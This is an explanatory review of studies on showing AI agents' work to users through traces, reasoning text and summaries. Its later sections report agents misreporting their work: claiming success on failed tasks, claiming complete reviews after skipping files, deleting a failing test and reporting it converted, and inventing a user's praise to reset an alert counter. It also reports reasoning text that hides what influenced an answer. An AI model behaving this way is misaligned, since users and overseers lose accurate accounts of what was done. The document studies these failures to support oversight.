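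Participants used the process to find errors as well as to excuse them, so hiding it and showing only whether the result meets each requirement would remove a way to catch mistakes. One participant noticed from a missing step that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the question required. People who had only the checklist complained of a lack of context, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the linked text. The linked text did not always mention the steps in the order they happened. Readers need to know that order to tell how much to discard, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

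On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least of the four displays but ranked it best for checking an answer. They liked the checklist most and ranked the flowchart last for checking.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unknown, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking an entry took the user to the matching passage in the step list and highlighted the evidence in the screenshot. The interface also had a short linked text, which most participants ignored.

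Twelve new participants from the same kind of background judged eight answers each, four with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The tasks rotated between the two displays, which removed the main flaw of the second study. Participants could use a web browser and had about five minutes per question.

Readers can work out from the published averages how many right and wrong answers people accepted, which is more informative than overall accuracy.

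| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

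People caught no more errors with the new interface than with the other display. Overreliance was 46% with both, and accuracy rose slightly only because people accepted two right answers they would otherwise have rejected.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, participants who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than those who accepted a right one. That doubt is useful because it might lead someone to check again before spending money. With the new interface, participants were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones.

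The study is too small to settle how large these effects are. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express them as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

| Effect of the new interface | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
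| Time when catching a wrong answer | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The results are therefore compatible with a large improvement in accuracy or a moderate decline. Only the rise in misplaced confidence has an interval that excludes zero, and it barely does so, with 11 missed errors on each side of the comparison.

Several things may explain why accuracy hardly changed. Participants tended to check what was easy to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Many used the browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. The green ticks may also have encouraged trust, since they repeated the agent's own claims in a more official-looking form. One participant was suspicious of the ticks because they showed no uncertainty.

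Even these results may overstate how well the interface works. Researchers who had studied each run prepared the highlights, requirements and assumptions by hand, and a program that produced them automatically would make mistakes. The participants were technology workers who had used agents, which could have affected the results in either direction. They probably know more than most lay users about how agents fail, but they may also be more comfortable with agents. The runs came from GPT-4o and GPT-5, older models whose mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than those of current agents.

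### Later studies with other users

Two later studies tested displays of finished runs on people outside a technology company, although neither group was fully representative of lay users. Flowcharts did better in the first, *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 20 people who used agents at least weekly, partly from developer forums. Thirteen had not built or edited an automated workflow in the past month.

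The Trace2Flow prototype draws a graph whose arrows show how information passed from one step to the next, not just the order of events. The program first matches the agent's recorded tool calls to a catalogue of known operations. A language model then works out how the operations fit together, and a final stage checks that every connection refers to a real step and that the data types are compatible. Users can open any step in the graph to see its input and output, and can run it again.

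Participants reviewed runs both with and without the graph. They correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it. The benefit depended on the kind of error.

| Error in the run | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two groups of news articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
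| The agent never wrote non-fiction books to a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent read the old customer reviews but did not use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the error changed the graph's shape. One participant saw two branches, each leading to a sheet, and pointed out that there should have been a third. The graph helped least with the fictional place, where the steps were correct but the content was wrong. The aquarium estimate most resembles the customer reviews case. A graph of the aquarium run would show the figure 30 entering the calculation without an arrow from any web page. The missing arrow is a clue, but four of the six people who could have found such a clue in the reviews task overlooked it.

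The headline result is hard to interpret because every run in the study contained an error. Someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the scores could reflect either better judgement or greater suspicion. Participants' descriptions of the missing branch suggest that the graph did more than make them suspicious, but a fair test would need to include successful runs.

Wu and colleagues also recorded how people checked. Those who looked only at the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them had counted three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet and assumed that nothing was wrong. Those who compared different sources, such as the original request and the spreadsheet, were right in 17 of 23. People looked only at the graph in only two sessions, and no one got the answer right in either. People chose their own methods, so careful people may be more likely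 both to compare sources and to catch errors.

The second study, by Zhang and colleagues, had participants who were closer to lay users. All 14 came from a research university, but half worked or studied outside computing, in fields such as law, business and journalism, and eight had never used an agent mode. The study tested HANSEL, a system that selects the pages the agent relied on for its answer, reopens them as live pages and highlights the relevant parts. It also repeats the agent's searches and filters, which an ordinary source link often loses. Someone who follows an ordinary link to "the cheapest apartment" may land on an unsorted list for another city.

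Each participant checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and had to correct any errors. The comparison display showed the agent's answer with ordinary source links, and both displays gave access to the step-by-step trace. With the tested display, the average time on correctly solved tasks fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. The share of correct final answers rose from 75% to 82%, which was not a statistically significant difference. When the agent was wrong, that share rose from 61% to 68%, or two more successes in 28 attempts.

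Much as in the Microsoft study, participants checked faster and became much more confident, but were little or no better at catching errors. This study used a different display and a somewhat broader group of people. The interviews point to a familiar explanation. Some participants used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own check, while others accepted the answer after confirming that the agent had taken the steps they expected.

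### Showing what the agent did not do

Most of these displays cover only what the agent did, but participants in the Microsoft studies also wanted to know what it had looked for without success and which other sources it could have used. One preferred the checklist because it was the only display that showed what the agent seemed unable to find. In the third study, every participant felt on at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete.

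A failed search appears in an execution trace, but a tool that shortens the trace may remove it. HANSEL instructs its model to leave out abandoned plans and blocked pages, and Zhang and colleagues excluded failed attempts when they decided which steps counted as evidence. That makes sense if the aim is to show what supports the answer, but in the aquarium run, the failed search for a youth price is the step that would show the family that $30 is a guess. HANSEL would probably drop that step, and the family would have to notice for themselves that none of the highlighted pages contains the number 30. HANSEL also sometimes mistook the model's reasoning for page content, so it could highlight a price that was never on the page.

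A lack of evidence pages can also be informative. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia and answered from "domain knowledge" rather than from any page. HANSEL would have no evidence pages to show for that answer, and even a user in a hurry might wonder why there were none.

Choices that the agent made silently are harder to show, because the agent may not have treated them as choices. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examined three deep research agents, which search many sources and write a report on what they find. When a request left out important information, the agents could return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without saying that anything was missing. Even if a user checked every citation in such a report and found them all accurate, the report would still answer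 the wrong question.

The checklist of assumptions shows users that a choice existed, but not whether it mattered. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) propose in *Agentic Path Maps* that agents also work out some of the paths they did not take and show the results side by side. They distinguish answers that fit the request as written from answers that fit the particular user, and point out that an agent that always finds the first kind may still not meet the user's needs. In the aquarium example, suppose Washington residents pay $34 per adult and $26 per youth, while everyone else pays $40 and $30 (all four prices are invented).

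| Membership | Savings at non-resident prices | Savings at resident prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Family, $249 | $191 | $127 |
| Dual Plus, $199 | $241 | $177 |

The family can find the answer that applies to them in this table without knowing anything about AI. The table also shows that residency changes the answer by $64 and the choice of membership by $50, so the family can see that the residency assumption deserves more attention.

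Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. One of the questions was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. Experts had drawn up several defensible analyses of the data, with results that ranged from negative to positive. Participants stated their belief, saw analyses they were told were AI-generated, and then stated their belief again. For one question they saw a single analysis, and for another either three or nine.

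The main measure was the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards a result as a share of the distance they could have moved:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief).

A parent who expects to save $91, reads $191 and settles on $171 has moved $80 of the $100 difference, a weight of 0.8. A weight of 0 means ignoring the result, and a weight of 1 means adopting it.

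When people saw several analyses, they gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight on this scale and ended up closer to the middle of the range. They also took more than two minutes longer and found the task harder. The comparison somewhat favours the new display, because the single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine. The result shows that people can anchor on an unrepresentative answer, but an agent's first answer will often be nearer the middle, where seeing alternatives would make less difference.

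Participants rarely thought of alternatives without help. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific variable or statistical model to change. These participants had some training in the subject, so it seems unlikely that a family would ask about Dual Plus without prompting.

Showing alternatives also lets users pick the one they already favour. One participant chose the analysis that best matched their existing beliefs, and a family that wants a membership could just as easily settle on the $241. Nine analyses had only slightly more effect than three and were no more engaging. Experts had already selected the sensible alternatives in this study, but an agent would have to find them itself, use extra computation and avoid carrying out any that spend the user's money.

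## Reasoning text: showing what a model writes before it answers

A reasoning trace is text that the model generates in the same way as its final answer, whereas an execution trace can be logged by software outside the model. *What is reasoning*, a developer's blog post from August 2026, illustrates this with gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of downloadable models. The model writes a marker that opens its analysis, then the analysis as ordinary text, then another marker that opens the answer. A program reads the markers and sends the analysis and the answer to different places.

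According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, models such as GPT-5.5 can reason between tool calls. Designers may want to show users this reasoning text because it can give a reason for an action, which the execution trace does not. However, nothing outside the model confirms that the stated reason is accurate.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google display

Most lay users never see a model's full reasoning text. In May 2026, Palod and colleagues observed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all displayed what appeared to be summaries of it. The companies' developer guides give more detail, but each product's developer still decides what its users see.

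OpenAI does not release the full reasoning text of the models it hosts, but it offers summaries. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers how to retrieve the full text from the downloadable models and says the hosted ones will not offer it "for the time being". A guide from Vercel, which gives developers access to many models, describes the summaries as an option for OpenAI's models, with GPT-6 Astra as an example. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, quotes the company's developer reference, which recommends the summaries for debugging and for understanding the model's reasoning. The thread reports a fault in which GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned nothing when asked for the "concise" version.

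With Claude 4 models, Anthropic gives developers a summary of the reasoning text by default, and its *Adaptive thinking* gives "preventing misuse" as a reason. With Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic leaves the text out unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic's *Migration guide* adds that Claude Fable 5.1 decides when and how much to reason. If a product shows no reasoning, the model may therefore have written none, or it may have written several pages and the developer didn't ask for a summary.

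Google replaced the full reasoning text of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its flagship model, with summaries. Developers on Google's forum called this a "massive regression", according to VentureBeat. They had used the text to find where a run went wrong and to adjust their instructions, and one complained of now having to "guess". Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google DeepMind, described the change as "purely cosmetic" and said it made the consumer app cleaner, since very few users read the text. But Kilpatrick accepted that developers had a case, and could imagine the full text becoming a requirement as AI systems grow more complex.

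Companies also have a commercial reason to hide the full text, because a competitor can use it to train a smaller model to imitate the larger one, a technique called distillation. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University and a co-author of Palod's, made this point to VentureBeat. He also offered a "cynical explanation", that OpenAI hid the text because people would notice how incoherent it was. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that reveals its full text, produced 30 pages of what Kambhampati called "pseudo-English" for a simple planning problem. Many of the studies below use DeepSeek-R1 because its text is available, so they test something that users of the best-known products do not see.

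### Testing whether the text is faithful

None of the companies' reasons concerns whether the text is faithful, that is, whether it matches what produced the answer. Researchers cannot simply look inside a large model to learn why it gave an answer, so they introduce a known cause for an answer and check whether the text mentions it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure. A model answers a multiple-choice question *x*. The researchers then add a hint *h* that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and ask again. They drop the cases in which the model does not switch to the hinted option. For the rest, where *c*ₕ is the reasoning text for the question with the hint,

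faithfulness = 1 if *c*ₕ mentions *h*, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the family adds "My brother says passes save about $240" to its request, and the agent's answer changes from $191 to $241. The reasoning text fails the test if it attributes the new figure to a cheaper membership and doesn't mention the brother's estimate.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young gave the same kinds of hint to 12 models with downloadable weights and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of texts that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage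 points apart. A designer therefore cannot assume that a figure for one model holds for another.

Young also searched for key words and found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. This measure is crude, because a mention of the hint isn't necessarily an acknowledgement that it influenced the answer. Even so, the gap suggests that a user who sees only the answer would miss most of these mentions.

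Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4. With ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. That rate is lower than Young's, but it includes trials in which the hint had no effect. In one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product, although a tag marked another option as verified. The trial counted as a failure to report a hint because the model's text did not mention the tag, even though an explanation of the answer hardly needed to mention a tag that had not affected it.

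Mehta's published counts allow a more useful estimate because every hint pointed to a wrong option. In the 3,819 main trials without an instruction to report hints, the models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint 382 times, or 10%. In a smaller test of seven types of hint, the models most often followed hints that appealed to a user's opinion, doing so in 45.5% of trials and mentioning the hint in 43.6%. This matters for lay users, who often include their own guess in a request.

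When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes in 99.4% of trials with ordinary instructions. Mehta takes this as evidence of deliberate omission. The inference is weak because, as Mehta acknowledges, asking about a hint encourages a yes. The 99.4% figure also seems inconsistent with the 317 trials that the study classes as "followed, denied in probe", unless the models in those trials admitted noticing the hint but denied that it had influenced them.

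A better instruction may not solve the problem. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. When told to look for hints and report them, the models mentioned the hint in every main trial, but in a separate test they also reported hints in 150 of 220 questions that contained none. In another test, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%. The false reports may be partly an artefact, because Mehta's program searched for words such as "hint" and would apparently have counted "I see no hints here" as reporting one.

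### Is the text unfaithful or only incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that the hint test confuses incomplete texts with inaccurate ones. A short text cannot contain everything that influenced an answer, so a text that omits the hint may still be right about what it includes. In the terms Kulesza and colleagues applied to the music recommender, it may be sound but incomplete.

For their first piece of evidence, they took reasoning texts that had failed the hint test, replaced each with three dots and asked the model to answer again. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer. This happened for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% in one.

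They also asked for many texts instead of one. If a model mentions the hint with probability *p* each time, the chance that at least one of *k* texts mentions it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

For one small Google model and the hint about the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint was close to 0.9. Zaman and Srivastava see this as a sign of incompleteness, because the model can mention the influence on another attempt and so does not always conceal it. But if *p* were the same for every question, a value of about 13% would produce that result, and the family sees only one text. Extra attempts hardly helped with hints in the formatting of the question.

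Their last argument is that a hint can influence the answer through the text without being mentioned in it. In the example of the brother, the figure of $240 might lead the model to write an argument for the cheaper membership, and that argument might then lead to the answer of $241.

Baker and colleagues offer a less demanding defence in a 2025 paper that Young describes. They argue that reasoning text can be useful for monitoring without mirroring the model's computation, as long as it tends to reveal the behaviour that matters. Such text is better for discovering problems than for ruling them out. In the aquarium run, a note about the missing youth price would reveal a problem, but if the text never mentions residency, the family cannot conclude that residency played no part.

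Critics object mainly to presenting the text as an explanation. According to Zaman and Srivastava, Barez and colleagues accept in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that the text is useful for communication and monitoring, but want additional checks that tie it to what happens inside the model. Kambhampati and colleagues object even to the words "reasoning" and "thoughts" and prefer "intermediate tokens" (tokens are the pieces of text a model produces one at a time). According to VentureBeat's summary of their argument, models trained on false reasoning followed by correct answers can learn to solve problems as well as models trained on carefully selected reasoning. The latest training methods also reward only the final answer, so nothing in the training requires the text before it to be a good account of anything.

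The two sides disagree more about what to promise the reader than about the evidence. Both could probably accept a panel headed "Notes the model wrote while working". The heading "How the AI reached this answer" is a stronger claim, and the hint tests contradict it too often for a product to use it without qualification.

### What readers take from the text

Even a faithful text can mislead people if they misunderstand how its parts depend on each other. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed one sentence at a time from reasoning texts about school mathematics. If the model then produced a different sentence later on, they counted the later sentence as dependent on the removed one. They showed 80 people with university degrees a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four had influenced it. People chose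 correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

One question, about a runner called James, shows why the task was so hard. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began the next sentence differently. Most readers would probably choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but removing that sentence had no effect because the length was also in the problem itself. Influence in this sense often concerns the order and wording of the text, which matters little to someone who wants to know whether a price is an estimate. The result counts more against the belief that people can follow a model's reasoning by reading it like a person's.

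Text that is useful to a model may also be unpleasant for people to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning text to answer questions about dates. They asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate five examples.

| Reasoning text | Typical rating for clarity (1 to 5) | Mental demand (1 to 5) | Value as training material |
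| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text from DeepSeek-R1 | about 3.4 | 4.7 | Best for three of the four models |
| Summary of that text | about 4.5 | 2.9 | In between |
| Explanation written afterwards | about 4.3 | 2.9 | In between |
| Short text that a program assembled from the relevant facts | about 4.8 | 2.3 | Among the worst |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should produce explanations for users separately instead of using one text for both purposes. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured how well the texts taught other models, not how much they helped the model that wrote them. The ratings also measure participants' feeling of understanding. Participants rated the summaries as having few gaps, although they never saw what had been left out.

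### Whether reasoning text helps people judge an answer

Palod and colleagues tested whether people who read such text become better at spotting wrong answers. High school graduates worked on eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian entrance exam for engineering colleges. The problems were too hard for most participants to solve, so they had to judge DeepSeek-R1's answers from what they saw. Half of those answers were wrong. Participants could earn a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

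Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote the arguments using only the question and the answer.

Palod and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all answers that people judged correctly, and recall, the share of right answers that they accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of wrong answers rejected, so

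wrong answers rejected = 2 × accuracy − recall.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | False trust rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 61% | 47% | 54% | 47% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% | 42% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% | 44% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% | 44% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% | 41% |

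(Another table in the paper gives figures that differ by about a percentage point.)

The figures do not support some of the paper's claims. It states that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust rate. Palod and colleagues mention this in a footnote and suggest that those participants had nothing on which to base their judgment. The paper also describes the two-sided explanation as the only one that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but people were equally accurate with the reasoning trace. With either display, they accepted right answers at a rate about 21 percentage points higher than wrong ones, compared with 8 points for the answer alone.

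The reasoning trace led people to accept more answers, mostly right ones but also some wrong ones, while the two-sided explanation made them more cautious. As in the earlier example of 100 answers, the more persuasive display does better when the AI is more accurate. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, they would judge 73% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation. They would still accept more of the wrong answers with the trace, which might matter more for medical questions.

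None of these differences is reliable. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the two-sided explanation's six-point advantage over the answer alone amounts to about six judgements. The standard error of such a difference is about seven points, even treating every judgement as independent. People who said they could not solve a problem most resemble lay users with a question outside their knowledge. Their accuracy was slightly higher with the reasoning trace (59%) than with the two-sided explanation (57%).

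After each problem, participants said whether the display had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the one-sided argument and 57% for the full reasoning trace. The one-sided argument, which people found most helpful, came from a model that had no information about how the AI reached its answer and had been told to explain why the answer was correct, whether or not it was.

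Participants judged answers more accurately when they found the reasoning trace unhelpful. They accepted 36% of the answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% accepted and 56% judged correctly when they found the trace helpful. Confusing, rambling text may be a sign that the model was struggling, so a display that tidies it up could remove a warning.

The two-sided explanation also has a weakness, because the model has to supply objections even when the answer is right. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, the objections were mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to divide by two. A reader who cannot do calculus can't tell that the AI avoided them. Two-sided explanations may work better for the aquarium task, where the family could check an objection such as "No page gave a youth price".

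### Structure and tone

When reasoning text is too long to read in full, software can organise it instead of cutting it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses a second model to divide the text into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and settling on an answer. Each phase appears as a block with a one-sentence summary, and users can open the block to read the original sentences. One layout fills the screen with the blocks, and another arranges them along a timeline.

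Eighteen people, 11 of them from computer science and engineering, used the layouts and the plain text on three problems. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with the layouts and 1 with the plain text. They also found the work easier with the layouts, and 17 of the 18 preferred one of them to the plain text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". Checking and revision made up 65% of the steps in one text and 88% in another, and several participants were surprised to see how much there was.

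Organising the text did not help people judge the answer. Seventeen of the 18 judged it correctly with the plain text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, which left almost no room for improvement, so the study does not show whether organising the text can help. The layouts did not save time either. Felder and colleagues do not claim that the text is faithful, and the second model's summaries can give a different impression from the text. In their example about saving for a wallet, it summarised the checking phase as "The LM rigorously verified its initial answer through multiple methods", which may reassure readers more than the repeated additions underneath would.

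Tone can affect whether people notice errors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI judgement, with its reasoning, about whether behaviour shown in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. The researchers planted an error in most of the reasoning texts, varied how confident the texts sounded, and asked participants whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

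| Reasoning text | Share of people who reported an error |
| --- | --- |
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| A necessary step missing | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as people who read sound reasoning. Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. They were also the most common fault in the reasoning texts that six models produced without planted errors. The aquarium run is missing a step if its reasoning text leaves out the question of where the family lives. Real users might notice fewer errors than these participants did, because no one asks them whether the text contains one.

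50.4% of people reported an error when the wording was cautious, with words such as "might" and "perhaps". The share fell to 47.0% with neutral wording and to 40.5% with confident wording such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". Trust in the system hardly changed, so asking users how much they trust a product would not have revealed the effect. These percentages seem to include texts without a planted error, since people reported an error in about 58% of the flawed texts alone. Confident wording may therefore have made people less likely to report an error whether or not there was one, rather than worse at telling sound reasoning from flawed.

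A second model could check for missing steps before the user sees the text, but Park and colleagues found that models also have difficulty noticing them. When asked generally about errors, one checker caught 31% of the omissions. When asked specifically to look for missing steps, it caught 90% but also wrongly flagged about half of the sound texts. A family that saw so many false alarms would soon ignore the warnings.

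## Summaries: turning a long record into a short account

Few users will read a whole execution or reasoning trace, so most of what they know about a run comes from a summary. The summary may be the agent's own report, an account another model writes from the execution trace, or a selection of examples that show how the agent tends to behave.

| Summary | Made from | What it may leave out | What it may invent |
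| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-report | The text available to the agent's model when the run ends | Skipped work, failed searches, estimates | Work that never took place |
| Account by another model | The execution trace | Steps that the second model overlooks or that nobody logged | Reasons for actions |
| Selected examples | Recordings of many runs | Whatever the selection rule ranks low | Nothing within a clip, though the clips together may give a false picture |

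For the aquarium run, a self-report could present the $30 as a published price. Another model, working from the trace, might add that the agent chose the Family membership "because it suits two children", although the trace contains no reason for the choice. A set of clips could show the agent finding prices on ten museum websites but leave out the eleventh, where it guessed.

### What agents report about their own work

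A self-report requires almost no extra work, since agents usually end a run with a message about what they did. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) checked how often that message disclosed a failure. Their agent operated a desktop computer on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer use. It averaged 82.9 points out of 100, against a human reference score of 72.4, and fell short of full marks on 71 tasks.

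| How the 71 failed runs ended | Runs |
| --- | --- |
| Claim of success, no obstacle acknowledged | 61 |
| Claim of success, obstacle acknowledged | 3 |
| Limit of 100 steps reached | 6 |
| Provider's content filter stopped the run | 1 |
| Declaration of failure | 0 |

The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls to the model. Some of the 71 runs may have been nearly right, because anything below full marks counted as a failure. But the published averages imply that these runs earned only about 13% of the available points.

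A user could learn almost nothing from the agent's claim of success, because the agent succeeded on 80.3% of all tasks and 80.7% of the tasks where it claimed success. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, succeeded on 32.1% of all tasks and 44.9% of those where it claimed success, so its claims were more informative, even though they were wrong more often.

The agent often expressed doubts in its reasoning text. In one failed run it wrote, "At this point, I should declare the task as infeasible," and then marked the task as done. Phrases such as "going in circles" or "not working" appeared in 59 of the 71 failed runs and in 131 of the 290 successful ones. Failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, which explains part of the difference. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. The agent left difficulties out of its final message that it had already described in its reasoning.

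Their remedy is an alarm that ignores the agent's final message. At each step *t*, a program combines several signs of trouble into a score *S*ₜ. The signs include phrases like those above, unusually long outputs and unexpected changes on the screen. The program then keeps a running total,

*W*ₜ = max(0, *W*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − 0.5),

and raises the alarm when *W*ₜ reaches a threshold. One odd step has little effect, but a long bad stretch adds up. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs only, so as to limit false alarms. With the limit at 10%, the alarm caught 42.3% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. At those rates, about three in five alarms on this set of tasks would be genuine, and a run without an alarm would still have about a 13% chance of having failed. Once a run was over, the amount of text that the agent had produced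 predicted failure almost as well as the full set of signs. A product could therefore add a useful warning quite cheaply, such as "This run took much longer than most successful ones."

### Reports on work that the agent skipped

An agent's own record shows which files it opened, so skipped work can be checked there, whereas a desktop task can fail without leaving any clear sign for the agent to report. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs, and every collection was small enough for the models to read in full. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. They also planted defects in the files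 to see what the agents would miss.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Planted defects missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Skipped files and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

366 agents touched every file, so fewer than half of the reports claiming a complete review could have been true, even if all 366 made that claim. The agents that reported skipping files missed the most defects, so an honest report doesn't mean the review was good. But it does let the reader decide whether to ask for a review of the skipped files.

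Agents misled their readers in different ways. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 36 and never simply left a gap unmentioned, while Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 8 but left the gap unmentioned in 54. Grok's reports would still mislead a reader who had learned to distrust explicit claims. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Reports from a company's more capable models were no more honest about the gaps than those from its less capable ones.

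Using subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts to do parts of the work, increased the number of files touched but did not make the reports reliable. When the instructions required subagents, between 83% and 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete were misleading, depending on the model. With subagents, the final report is a summary of other summaries. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims "without verifying them".

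These rates do not apply to everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the collections demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. A model sorted the reports into the four groups, though software determined which files the agents had touched.

Figures from real use are far lower. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 public programming sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 of Transluce's own. "Severe" covers only blatant or consequential cases, and most of these sessions were probably not the kind of long review that leads agents to skip files. In one session, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted ✅". Its reasoning text mentioned the deletion,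 but a user shown only the report would have seen the conversion marked as complete.

### Newer models and the laboratories' own tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, scores how often the model falsely claims to have completed a task and how often it fails to disclose "bad or lazy behavior". Another model set up about 4,100 test investigations, and a model also judged the results. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims of completion than earlier Claude models. Because the scenarios were artificial and many were designed to provoke misbehaviour, the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how often a user will encounter a false report.

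Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. In one case, Fable 5.1 was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reported that a user had told it "well done Claude!" and reset the counter, but no such user existed. Anthropic says such erratic behaviour is very rare, occurring in less than 0.001% of monitored outputs. The example is still useful because a family would immediately recognise a false statement about themselves, such as "You confirmed that you live outside Washington", but not one about someone else, such as "The aquarium confirmed the price".

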